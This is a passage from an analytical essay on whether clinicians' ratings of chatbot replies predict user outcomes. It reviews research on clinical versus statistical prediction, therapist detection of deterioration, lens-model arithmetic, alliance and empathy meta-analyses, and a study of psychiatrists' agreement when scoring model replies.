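Meehl supplied the best-known argument for the clinician. A formula might give a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, the user in the running example might have mentioned, twenty messages earlier, that their friends kept pressing them to drink. A clinician who read the whole conversation would see that asking about a missed friend was now riskier. But people make too many such exceptions. In another study from Meehl's book, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and 11 were less accurate than a two-variable equation. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction and could adjust it, they tended to make it worse, although the evidence for this was borderline.

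Meehl told the Midwestern Psychological Association that clinicians have some powers that are practically impossible to duplicate, because they are organisms like their clients, but that these powers do not show in straight prediction. Clinicians may therefore be more useful for writing candidate replies, or thinking of ways a reply could go wrong, than for predicting which of two replies will help.

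### Why doctors did better

Formulas don't always outperform clinicians. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that compared doctors' judgments with statistical rules on the same patients, for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and throat infections. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, doctors and rules missed a similar share of cases, though in nine of these the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed fewer cases in two comparisons, but raised more false alarms in both, and it missed more cases in the other eight.

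One of these studies followed 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung. The doctors caught 71% of the clots and correctly cleared 69% of the patients who had none. A checklist caught 96% of the clots but cleared only 25% of the patients without one. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan. Sanders and colleagues conclude that differences between doctors and rules probably come more from their thresholds for calling a patient sick than from how well each can tell sick patients from healthy ones.

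These doctors had advantages that someone rating chatbot replies lacks. In 33 of the comparisons, they collected their findings in a structured way, which may have prompted them to check the same signs the rule uses. They were also judging something already present in the patient's body, and in ordinary practice they often learn soon afterwards from a scan or laboratory test whether they were right.

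### Predicting which clients will get worse

In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure* (2005), Hannan, Lambert and colleagues tested whether therapists could tell which of their clients were heading for a bad result. Michael Lambert, who developed the OQ-45 questionnaire, gives the fullest account in his *Presidential address* (2007). Twenty trainees and twenty experienced professionals took part for three weeks. After every session, they predicted whether the client would end therapy worse off than at the start. They knew that OQ-45 scores would be used to judge who had deteriorated, and that about 8% of clients usually do, but they could not see their clients' scores.

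The therapists predicted that three of the 550 clients would deteriorate, whereas a rate of 8% would mean 44. Forty clients did deteriorate, including only one of the three. Lambert (2015) adds in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* that a trainee made the one correct prediction, so the experienced professionals identified none of the clients who got worse.

The study compared the therapists' predictions with those of an alarm system built on the OQ-45. Lambert's team had used the records of 11,492 patients, sorted into 50 bands by starting score, to work out how clients at each level of distress usually progress. The system raises an alarm when a client's score is well above what is typical for that starting point and session. Published accounts differ on how many deteriorating clients it caught. Lambert gave 77% in his address and 36 out of 40, or 90%, in 2015. *Top 10 Things Learned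 After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (2016) gives 85%. The abstract of the original study reports 100%, with 85% caught by the third session. The number of clients varies too. The 2016 article reports that 7.6% of the 550 deteriorated, which is about 42, while Lambert spoke of 40 out of about 350 in an interview with the psychologist Tony Rousmaniere. In every account, the therapists missed nearly all the deteriorating clients and the system caught most of them.

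The system also raised what Lambert calls numerous false alarms. He gives no count for this study, but across several studies the system typically caught about 88% of the clients who deteriorated, and only about 20% of its alarms were correct. Applying these rates to 550 clients, of whom 40 deteriorate, gives a rough comparison:

| | Therapists | Alarm system at its typical rates |
|---|---|---|
| Clients flagged | 3 | about 175 |
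| Flagged clients who deteriorated | 1 | about 35 |
| False alarms | 2 | about 140 |
| Deteriorating clients missed | 39 | about 5 |
| Share of all predictions that were correct | 93% | about 74% |

Lambert's rounded figures are not fully consistent. He puts the system's overall accuracy at about 80%, which would mean about 105 false alarms rather than 140. With either figure, the therapists were right more often than the system, because almost no clients deteriorate and the therapists almost never predicted that one would. Someone who never predicted deterioration would have matched them, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a forecaster when the outcome is rare. If an alarm only prompts a therapist to ask how things are going, 140 false alarms may be worth accepting to find 34 more people who are getting worse.

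The study is less clear about how well the therapists could judge risk. They had to answer yes or no, so a therapist who thought each client had at most a 30% chance of getting worse would sensibly answer "no" every time. They might have done much better if they had ranked their clients by risk. They also correctly identified 16 clients who were worse off at a particular session than at the start, but did not take this as a sign of how therapy would end. The therapists and the system also had different information. The system used OQ-45 scores to predict a later OQ-45 score, which Lambert acknowledges as a limitation, while the therapists had to guess what their clients would write on a form. Lambert is also a partner in the company that sells the system.

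Therapists' optimism about their own clients probably contributed as well. Someone rating a stranger's chat has less reason to expect a good outcome, so they could be more realistic. But they also know far less than a therapist who has just spent an hour with the client.

Therapists can often help once they are warned that a client is off track. In six studies by Lambert's group, 20.1% of off-track clients deteriorated under usual care, compared with 5.5% when therapists received alarms and a tool for working out what was wrong. Studies by other teams have mostly found smaller benefits, but the results still suggest that therapists had more trouble noticing the problem than responding to it. A developer might likewise get more from clinicians by telling them how similar users had fared and asking what to say next.

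### What therapists notice, and how good they think they are

Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, tested whether therapists notice when clients deteriorate, without asking for predictions. They searched five years of records at a university counselling centre for sessions at which a client's OQ-45 score was at least 14 points worse than at intake. Then they read the note the therapist had written after the session. Of 70 notes, 15 (21%) mentioned that the client was worse, and two recorded an improvement. Another six contained the OQ-45 score with no comment on the change.

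Hatfield and colleagues also looked for sudden declines, because it is hard for a therapist to compare a client today with the same client several weeks and many appointments ago. They found 41 sessions at which the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session. Only 13 of the notes (32%) mentioned a decline. Therapists do not write down everything they notice, so the true detection rates may be higher, but a case note is meant to record a decline that large.

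In a separate survey, Hatfield and colleagues asked practising psychologists how they know when a client has got worse. Of the 36 who gave usable answers, 17 said that the client tells them, and only four mentioned a rating scale. Relying on clients to speak up is risky. Lambert cites research in which clients watched recordings of their sessions and revealed that they had hidden negative reactions from their therapists. The user in the running example may also be hiding a negative reaction, and a rater who reads a cheerful "thanks, that helps" has no way to detect it.

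Therapists are also poor judges of their own results. Lambert describes a survey by Walfish and colleagues (2012) in which therapists estimated that about 85% of their clients improved. Measured improvement rates are closer to two thirds in clinical trials and one third in routine care. About 90% of the therapists placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession, and none thought they were below average. Definitions may partly explain the gap in improvement rates, since a therapist can reasonably count a client as improved after a change of less than 14 points, but they don't explain how therapists ranked themselves. Developers should therefore be wary of giving extra weight to labels from confident raters.

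*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler et al., 2009) combined 75 studies with 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more education or clinical experience made more accurate judgments, by 0.12 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one about 53% of the time. This is a more direct test of judgment than whether therapists' clients do better as the years go by. The benefit is too small to justify choosing raters by seniority alone.

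### Suicide risk

Suicide is the outcome developers most want to prevent, but neither clinicians nor formulas can predict very accurately who will attempt it. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford et al., 2019) pooled eight studies of 22,499 people whom clinicians had classified as at high or low risk. The clinicians put only 31% of those who later harmed themselves in the high-risk group, and 22% of the patients in that group went on to self-harm.

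Statistical methods have not solved the problem of predicting suicide. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) reviewed 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. More complex models can rank people by risk more accurately. But *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 such models and found that, in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did.

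Much of the difficulty in predicting suicide comes from its rarity. Suppose that 20 people in a population of 100,000 will die by suicide in the coming year. A formula that flags 80% of them and wrongly flags only 10% of everyone else would be impressive by the standards of this field. But it would flag 16 people who will die by suicide and about 10,000 who will not, so only roughly one flag in 600 would be correct.

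Clinicians can still be useful raters of conversations about suicide, because recognising that a message hints at suicidal thoughts is a different task from predicting a death. But a rater should not prefer a light-touch reply on the grounds that this particular user is unlikely to act. It makes more sense to judge whether the reply meets a professional standard, for instance by asking directly about suicidal thoughts and offering a way to get help, whatever the rater's guess about the user.

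### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts have excellent intuition. Experienced firefighters can sense that a building is about to collapse, and chess masters see strong moves at a glance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts like these, agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuitions. The situation must contain cues that are regularly connected with what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. They also agreed that feeling confident is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

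Rating replies meets the first condition better for some judgments than for others. The text of a reply contains good cues to whether it is warm, endorses the user's account or overlooks a hint of danger. It contains much weaker cues to how the user will be doing in a month, because that depends heavily on their health, work and relationships, and on what else the chatbot says in the meantime.

Kahneman points out in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that psychotherapists constantly see how clients react to what they say, so they can learn which words and tone will calm someone down or win their trust. But they get little usable feedback about long-term results, a problem that Lambert and Lo Coco (2013) also describe in *Simple Methods for Enhancing Patient Outcome in Routine Care*. By this reasoning, a clinician's judgment about which reply will make a user feel better tonight deserves more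 trust than the same clinician's judgment about which reply will leave the user less lonely months later.

Raters usually get less feedback than therapists do. They choose a reply and move on to the next pair, often without seeing how the user answered. At most, a supervisor may tell them that other raters chose differently. That feedback can teach them to apply a rubric consistently, which is useful if the labels are meant to reflect a professional standard, but it cannot teach them which replies help unless whoever wrote the rubric already knew. A rater could label 50,000 pairs this way and become fast, consistent and confident without getting better at predicting outcomes.

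The doctors in the review by Sanders and colleagues were in a much better position to make accurate predictions, which may partly explain why they did about as well as the formulas.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

In training, a reward model stands in for the raters. Psychologists have studied simpler models of human judges since the 1960s, and found that a model can be more accurate than the judge it is based on.

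The usual explanation relies on the lens model, an idea of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, as if looking through a lens. For a chatbot reply, the cues might be how warm it is, how far it endorses the user's account, and whether it asks about other people. One can fit one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. The judge's accuracy is then

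r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome. Re is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the first formula tracks the outcome. Rs is the judge's consistency, or how closely the second formula reproduces the ratings. G is the match between the two formulas' predictions, which is high if the judge weighs the cues roughly according to how well they predict the outcome. C measures any valid knowledge the judge has that the formulas leave out, such as knowing that someone has a broken leg.

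Suppose the environment's predictability is 0.5, which is probably generous for the effect of a single reply. The judge's consistency is 0.7 and the match is 0.8. If the judge has no extra knowledge, C is 0 and the judge's accuracy is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

Now let the second formula, the model of the judge, do the rating instead. It weighs the cues as the judge does, mistakes included, but it never has a bad day and always gives the same rating to the same cues. Its consistency is therefore 1, and its accuracy is

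0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40

The model has no information about outcomes that the judge lacked. The whole improvement comes from removing inconsistency.

Linear models of real judges also predict better than the judges themselves, usually with smaller gains. Robyn Dawes collected several examples in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one, clinicians used personality test results to tell whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Their judgments correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses on average, and linear models fitted to their judgments reached 0.31. In another, a university admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the students, and a model fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25.

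Dawes also tried formulas that fixed the direction of each cue in advance and gave every cue equal weight. These did better still, at 0.34 for the patients and 0.48 for the students. So choosing the right cues, and knowing whether each was a good or a bad sign, mattered more to the models' success than how the experts weighed them. This again favours asking clinicians to choose the criteria in a rubric over asking them for an overall verdict.

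A judge with real extra knowledge can be as accurate as the model. In the worked example, the second half of the equation comes to about 0.62 × C, so a C of 0.2 raises the judge's accuracy from 0.28 to 0.40, the same as the model's. Some of the judge's apparent inconsistency would then be good judgment based on information missing from the formula. For example, a clinician might mark Reply B down because the user mentioned earlier that friends had pressed them to drink. This would count as inconsistent only if the list of cues left out what the user said earlier.

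A reward model is far more flexible than these linear formulas. Its input is the whole text, so in principle it can learn some exceptions that a short list of cues would miss. It can also learn accidental patterns, such as raters' tendency to choose the longer reply, and with too few labels it may reproduce some of the noise. But it removes inconsistency in much the same way as the formulas do. If a clinician prefers Reply B on Monday and Reply A when tired on Friday, or two clinicians differ for no particular reason, these differences tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

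Errors that the raters share do not cancel. Suppose clinicians generally overrate questions about friends because such questions work better in a consulting room than in a chat. A reward model trained on their labels would learn to overrate these questions too, and the chatbot would ask them more consistently than any of the clinicians would have. Hiring more clinicians with the same habit could raise accuracy in the worked example from 0.28 to 0.40, but no further. Getting closer to the limit of 0.50 would require raters who make different mistakes, or evidence of what happened to the users.

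## Whether ratings of therapy sessions track client improvement

Psychotherapy researchers often have both ratings of what a helper said and a record of how the client did afterwards, a combination that developers lack. Raters listen to a recorded session or read the transcript and score it by some standard, and the researchers compare the scores with changes in the clients' symptoms. This is the closest precedent for labelling a chatbot's replies, because these raters also judge words that someone else chose. Their ratings are useful if clients improve more after highly rated sessions, even if the raters cannot predict who will recover.

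The results come as correlations, which are hard to relate to choices between two replies. But suppose a developer picks two clients at random and bets that the one with the better-rated session will improve more. If ratings and outcomes are both roughly normally distributed, the developer wins with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation between ratings and outcomes, and the arcsine is in radians. With a correlation of 0.1 the developer would win 53% of these bets, and with 0.3 about 60%. Tossing a coin would win 50%.

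### What experts score

Experts usually score therapists on adherence or competence. Adherence is how much the therapist used the techniques the treatment prescribes. Competence is how skilfully and appropriately they used them. A therapist who works through a list of prescribed questions while the client is in tears might score high on adherence and low on competence. Integrity covers both, as well as whether the therapist avoided techniques from other treatments.

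In *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) recommend collecting such scores by having more than one rater assess a random sample of recorded sessions, using a tested scale and a detailed manual. Even specialists need preparation for this. In the Swedish study by Bergvall and colleagues, the raters were psychologists who taught advanced courses in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. They trained together for eight hours on three practice sessions, none of which involved a depressed patient. The researchers later found that the raters had scored one item inconsistently for depression, and it had to be clarified and rescored for all 12 depressed patients.

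An early meta-analysis of 32 samples (Webb et al., 2010) found that client outcomes correlated 0.02 with ratings of therapists' adherence to the treatment and 0.07 with ratings of their competence. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Even if the 0.07 is accurate, a developer who used experts' competence scores to predict which of two clients improved more would be right about 52% of the time.

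Power and colleagues analyzed 62 studies and again found no significant link between adherence and outcome. Competence correlated with outcome at 0.17, but only in studies that ignored which clients shared a therapist. A warm therapist may get high competence scores and good results with most clients for reasons that have little to do with technique. Seven studies used multilevel models to account for this, and their average correlation was 0.03. The confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so these studies are consistent with both a correlation of 0.17 and no correlation.

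Integrity had the most consistent results. Its average correlation with outcome was 0.15 in the simpler studies and 0.23 in the multilevel ones, both statistically significant. But these averages come from just four and three samples, respectively. Researchers also defined integrity differently, and some combined adherence and competence into one score. It would therefore be premature to conclude that experts can identify helpful sessions by scoring integrity.

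Power and colleagues suggest several reasons why newer research finds stronger links than Webb and colleagues did. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s had no real measure of adherence or competence. Researchers instead counted particular actions, such as how often therapists interpreted clients' feelings toward them, or checked off techniques from a general list that therapists did not have to follow. Later studies used better scales and more careful sampling, and many tested treatments designed for one specific condition. These explanations are plausible but hard to confirm. Stricter selection of studies does not seem to explain the difference, because the correlation for competence stayed at 0.17 when Power and colleagues added nine results that they had excluded but Webb's team had included.

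Competence scores tracked outcomes best in cognitive therapy and in treatments for anxiety and depression. An earlier meta-analysis of seven CBT studies by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. In treatments for addiction and in emotion-focused therapy, higher competence scores went with worse outcomes. Power and colleagues think competence may matter more in CBT because its techniques are more numerous and more complicated. If so, the evidence for expert ratings is weakest for conversations like the one about friends, which follow no treatment manual.

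However, these studies may understate how well experts can judge chatbot replies. Many of them were clinical trials, in which training and supervision had already made the therapists similar. Scores are unlikely to predict outcomes well when almost everyone gets the same one. Chatbots may produce a much wider range of replies, including some that no supervised therapist would give, and raters may find it easier to tell these apart.

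### Ratings by clients, observers and therapists

Power and colleagues left out competence ratings by clients and therapists. Research on the alliance and on empathy allows a comparison, because clients, therapists and observers have all rated both.

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) is the largest review of the alliance, covering 295 samples with around 30,000 clients. A typical questionnaire asks whether client and therapist respect each other and agree on what to work on. Overall, the alliance correlated 0.28 with outcome. After adjustment for overlapping results within studies, the correlation was 0.25 for clients' ratings and 0.22 for both observers' and therapists' ratings. The differences between the groups of raters were not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The newer data do not support the suggestion in earlier reviews that therapists'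 ratings track outcome least well.

For empathy, *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) also found an overall correlation of 0.28, across 82 samples and 6,138 clients. Clients' ratings predicted outcomes best, according to a summary by Mad in America, a mental health news site. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), reports correlations of 0.32 for clients' ratings, 0.25 for observers' and 0.20 for therapists', though the clients' lead was again not significant.

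| What the rater scored | Rater | Correlation with outcome | Chance of picking the client who improves more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence (Power and colleagues) | Expert | 0.06 | 52% |
| Competence, simpler studies | Expert | 0.17 | 55% |
| Competence, multilevel studies | Expert | 0.03 | 51% |
| Integrity, simpler studies | Expert | 0.15 | 55% |
| Integrity, multilevel studies | Expert | 0.23 | 57% |
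| Alliance (Flückiger and colleagues) | Client | 0.25 | 58% |
| Alliance | Observer | 0.22 | 57% |
| Alliance | Therapist | 0.22 | 57% |
| Empathy (Elliott and colleagues, 2011) | Client | 0.32 | 60% |
| Empathy | Observer | 0.25 | 58% |
| Empathy | Therapist | 0.20 | 56% |

What the raters scored seems to matter at least as much as who they were. Observers' ratings of the relationship tracked client improvement about as well as clients' ratings did, even though observers often hear only some of the sessions and clients attend them all. They also did somewhat better than experts' ratings of technique. This suggests that third parties could supply useful labels, but it gives less reason to hope that clinicians' technical knowledge will make their labels more valid. The studies of technique and of the relationship covered different therapies and clients, so small differences between their results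 mean little.

The 2011 review also covered tests of empathic accuracy, in which the therapist fills in a questionnaire as they think the client would and researchers compare the answers with the client's own. These scores did not predict outcomes (a correlation of 0.08, from only five results). Guessing correctly how a client sees themselves may be a different skill from making them feel understood.

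Raters can predict outcomes about equally well without agreeing with each other. In *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, a study of young people in mental health and addiction treatment, therapists who generally reported strong alliances were no more likely than others to have clients who did (a correlation of −0.01). When a client felt an unusually strong alliance with their therapist, the therapist was only slightly more likely to feel the same about that client (0.14, not quite significant). In the 2011 review of empathy, clients' ratings also agreed only moderately with ratings made from recordings.

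Low agreement can be useful, because it may mean that the raters notice different things. Suppose clients' ratings correlate 0.25 with outcome, therapists' ratings correlate 0.22, and the two correlate 0.1 with each other. The average of the two, after putting them on the same scale, would correlate

(0.25 + 0.22) / √(2 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.32

with outcome, which is better than either alone. If the two correlated 0.5 with each other, the average would reach only 0.27. This is an argument for panels that include both users and clinicians, at least when both groups have some validity to begin with.

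### What clients and therapists value

*A Qualitative Approach to Understanding the Holistic Experience of Psychotherapy Among Clients* (Seow, Sambasivam and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 15 clients of a psychiatric hospital in Singapore. The word they used most to describe their therapists was "understanding". Most also said that their therapist listened and gave good advice. Some did not know what kind of therapy they were getting. Clinicians at the hospital had referred most of the participants, so clients who disliked their therapists were probably underrepresented.

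By contrast, the 26-item scale that Bergvall and colleagues developed for CBT covers things like setting an agenda, following up on homework and challenging beliefs, but not warmth. Patients, therapists and observers all used versions of it. Patients rated their therapists' adherence to CBT as high, observers rated it as moderate, and therapists' own ratings fell in between. None of the three groups' ratings predicted how patients did, although with 85 patients the study could easily have missed a correlation as small as those in the table.

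Clients also seem to judge the relationship as a whole. In an older review that Elliott and colleagues cite, ratings of a therapist's empathy correlated 0.62 with ratings of their genuineness and 0.53 with ratings of how positively they regarded the client. These qualities differ in theory, but a client who likes their therapist may rate all three highly. A developer who asks users to score empathy, honesty and respect separately might therefore get similar scores for each.

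A client's comfort is not always a good guide to whether therapy is working. In exposure therapy, for example, a person with a phobia faces what they fear, and the anxiety this causes is a necessary part of the treatment. In *No pain, no gain revisited*, Verkooyen, Broers and Dandachi-FitzGerald (2024) asked Dutch patients halfway through short-term treatment about their good and bad experiences. In the 80 patients they analysed, more positive experiences predicted lower distress on the OQ-45 at the end of treatment, after adjusting for distress at the start. Negative experiences, which 69% of patients reported, did not predict lower distress.

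This suggests that developers should give more weight to a user's approval of a reply than to their discomfort with it. If the user in the running example finds the question about a missed friend unpleasant, that is weak evidence that Reply B was a mistake. But 50 of the 130 patients who joined the study are missing from the analysis. Although they were about as distressed as the others at the start, those with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to stop answering questionnaires. The users most hurt by a reply may likewise be missing from a chatbot's data.

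### Whether good sessions cause improvement

A developer who trains a chatbot to produce highly rated replies assumes that whatever earned the ratings also helps people. The correlations between session ratings and client improvement could have other explanations.

Clients who are already getting better may give their therapists credit for it. Someone who has started to sleep again is likely to feel that therapy is going well and that the therapist understands them. Consistent with this, Flückiger and colleagues found that the alliance correlated 0.30 with outcome when researchers measured it near the end of therapy, but 0.22 when they measured it in the first five sessions. The results for adherence and competence may have the same problem, because Power and colleagues preferred the ratings closest to the end of therapy when a study offered several. One of the "positive experiences" in the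 study by Verkooyen and colleagues was feeling more confident about oneself, which is close to being an outcome.

However, early improvement cannot easily explain the whole link. In 66 of the studies that Flückiger and colleagues reviewed, adjusting for factors such as clients' initial severity and early progress lowered the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, and the difference was not significant. Several studies have also followed clients from session to session and found that when a client's alliance with the therapist grew stronger, that client's symptoms tended to improve afterwards. This is better evidence than a single comparison across clients, though something else in the client's life could still have improved both.

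Clients often supply both the rating and the outcome, which can inflate the correlation between them. Suppose the client's mood that day explains 10% of the variation in their rating of the therapist and 10% of the variation in their measured improvement. That alone would produce a correlation of √(0.1 × 0.1), or 0.10, even if the therapist had no effect. A correlation of 0.10 is larger than the gap between clients and observers for either alliance or empathy, so clients' slightly higher correlations may not reflect better judgment. A lasting tendency to give cheerful answers matters less because it affects the questionnaires both before and after therapy and mostly cancels out.

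*Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found that patients who saw more empathy in their doctor were less anxious afterwards, more satisfied and in better emotional health. The doctors' ratings of their own empathy predicted none of these outcomes and correlated only 0.12 with the patients' ratings. Such results are hard to interpret. Patients may be better judges of empathy, but because the outcomes were all feelings they reported themselves, calmer patients may simply have answered every question more favourably.

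Flückiger and colleagues compared alliance studies that used different sources of outcome data. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.25 when clients reported the outcome, 0.22 when independent observers did, and 0.23 for other sources such as dropout and hospital readmission. Most of the link therefore seems to remain when someone else judges whether the client got better. The evidence on empathy is more open to doubt because the 2011 review counted clients' satisfaction as an outcome. Empathy was slightly more predictive of broad measures like this, which partly measure the same thing as empathy ratings.

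Some clients would also make almost any therapist look good. They trust people quickly, do what they agreed to do between sessions, and might have recovered with someone else. The study of young people fits this explanation. Therapists whom clients generally rated highly were no more likely to have clients with good outcomes, but clients who rated the alliance more highly than the same therapist's other clients did had better outcomes. Those clients may have been easier to help or unusually well matched with that therapist. Either way, copying the therapist's words would not reproduce the result with other people.

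Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, drew on much more research and reached a different conclusion. They pooled 827 results and used the number of patients per therapist in each study as an indirect index of how much therapists contribute to the link between alliance and outcome. The index was still related to the strength of the link after they controlled for who had rated the alliance and the outcome. Part of the link therefore probably comes from therapists, though an indirect index cannot show how large that part is. The film test that Anderson and colleagues used avoids the problem of easy clients, because every therapist responds to the same filmed clients. Preference labels share this advantage when raters compare two replies to the same message, because an easy user cannot make one reply look better than the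 other.

A technique can also help clients more than its correlation with outcomes suggests. Therapists may keep more strictly to the manual when a client is doing badly, or reflect feelings more often when a client is upset. The technique would then be associated with poor outcomes even if it helped, just as people who take the most painkillers tend to be in the most pain. This could partly explain why adherence seems to make no difference. Developers should therefore be careful about drawing lessons from what therapists say most often to clients who recover.

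### From a session to a single reply

*Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* explains that researchers can code therapy by session or by utterance. Coding utterances by hand is slow, but a language model can do it for thousands of sessions. Online therapy by text is especially convenient to code because the transcript already contains everything the therapist and client said to each other.

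*Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* summarises the best-known work of this kind, by Ewbank and colleagues (2020), and a follow-up study of what patients write. Ewbank and colleagues applied deep learning to large sets of patient data from online CBT and found that patients had higher odds of improving, and of staying engaged, when more of the session went to cognitive and behavioural techniques. Some talk unrelated to treatment, such as greetings, can be important to a session, but too much appeared harmful. Patients who expressed a wish or commitment to change were also more likely to improve.

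These findings offer some support for Reply B, which at least moves toward doing something about the lost friendships. But the studies did not assign techniques at random. A patient who is recovering and wants to work leaves more time for techniques, while a reluctant one may stick to small talk. The patients' statements about change are even harder to interpret, because they may show that the therapist said something useful or that the patient arrived ready to change. The patients had also signed up for CBT and presumably expected to work on their problems, whereas someone who opens a chatbot late at night may only want company.

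Research on single conversations is closer to how people use chatbots. In *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, a study of calls to a mental health helpline, callers were less distressed at the end of calls in which the counsellor got higher empathy ratings. The correlations were −0.41 and −0.44 on two of the three rating scales, and −0.23 on the third, which was not significant. Ratings were almost unrelated to callers' distress at the start, so the result is not explained by some callers being calmer to begin with. But a rater who hears someone calm down may well conclude that the counsellor was empathic. The study also measured relief by the end of the call, which is weak evidence of how the callers were doing a month later.

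For some of the oldest empathy ratings, trained raters listened to even shorter extracts, of two to five minutes, and judged whether the therapist's response took something away from what the client had said, matched it or added to it. On this scale, Reply A roughly matches the user's message. Reply B adds to it if the user does miss a friend, but takes something away if the user hears the question as criticism. A rater would need to know how the user took Reply B to score it properly.

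Going from an extract to a single reply weakens the link with outcomes further. Suppose the score for a whole session correlates 0.25 with the client's improvement, and the session consists of 40 replies that contribute equally and vary independently of each other. The score for one reply would then correlate

0.25 / √40 = 0.04

with improvement, and betting on it would succeed about 51% of the time. In practice, replies by the same therapist resemble one another, so each one carries some information about the rest. If the scores of any two replies in a session correlate 0.2, the figure rises to 0.12, or 54% of bets.

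These figures understate the value of labels for training. A single reply may hardly matter to a user, but the chatbot applies what it learned from the labels in every conversation. Asking about a user's friends might help a little each time, and the benefit could add up over months. Harm could add up in the same way if the chatbot always agreed that other people are to blame.

But the effects of individual replies cannot always simply be added together. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on a technique many therapists learn early, restating what the client has just said. Across 43 samples, the use of these reflections was almost unrelated to how well therapy worked, although therapists' empathy in general does predict outcomes. Elliott and colleagues argue that success depends on when and how the therapist offers a reflection,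 and on adjusting if it misses the mark. A reward model that learned to favour reflections wherever they occur would therefore reward a visible sign of empathy regardless of whether it was used in a way that seems to help.

A single session is too short for some ratings. When Bergvall and colleagues had observers score one session instead of the whole treatment, they dropped four items, including the one on setting goals for therapy. For most groups of techniques, they counted only the two highest-scoring items, since no therapist can use every technique in an hour. Someone rating a single reply has to make far larger allowances. Reply A would be a reasonable way to begin a conversation that later turned to the user's friends, but a poor answer to the same message every evening for a month.

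Flückiger and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can code a single response as "the alliance" because the alliance develops through the exchange between two people. In a session they describe, a client complains that keeping a diary of thoughts is silly and hard work. The therapist sympathises, picks up on a joke and lets the client talk about a wilder life before marriage. The client turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at that past might lead to. The therapist then asks whether the client's wife is reading the diary, and the client admits to being unsure whether to discuss it with her. A rater who saw only the opening complaint might have preferred a reply that encouraged the client to try harder.

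## How far clinicians agree about AI responses

Clinicians who rate chatbot replies often lack the shared manual and specific target treatment that raters of therapy sessions usually have. Low agreement limits what a developer can learn from their labels, because a label that depends mostly on who gave it carries little information about the reply. Published estimates of agreement range from worse than chance to nearly perfect. Much of that variation seems to come from what researchers asked the raters to judge, and less from who the raters were.

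### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The lowest estimates of agreement come from Jafari and colleagues. They wrote 90 messages from invented users with problems such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user says they are drinking far more than before and failing at work, while another with an equally serious problem mentions only that their after-work routine has become more elaborate and that mornings are hard. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered the messages.

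Three psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of experience then scored all 360 replies on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one. Each factor had a scale from 1 to 5 with a written description of every level. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on other replies and discussing where their scores differed.

In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described quite different priorities. One put safety first and began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about engagement, because a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. The third emphasised cultural context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. This psychiatrist also gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional.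 The table labels each psychiatrist's average scores with their priority.

| Factor | ICC for one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Average score: safety | Average score: engagement | Average score: culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
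| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

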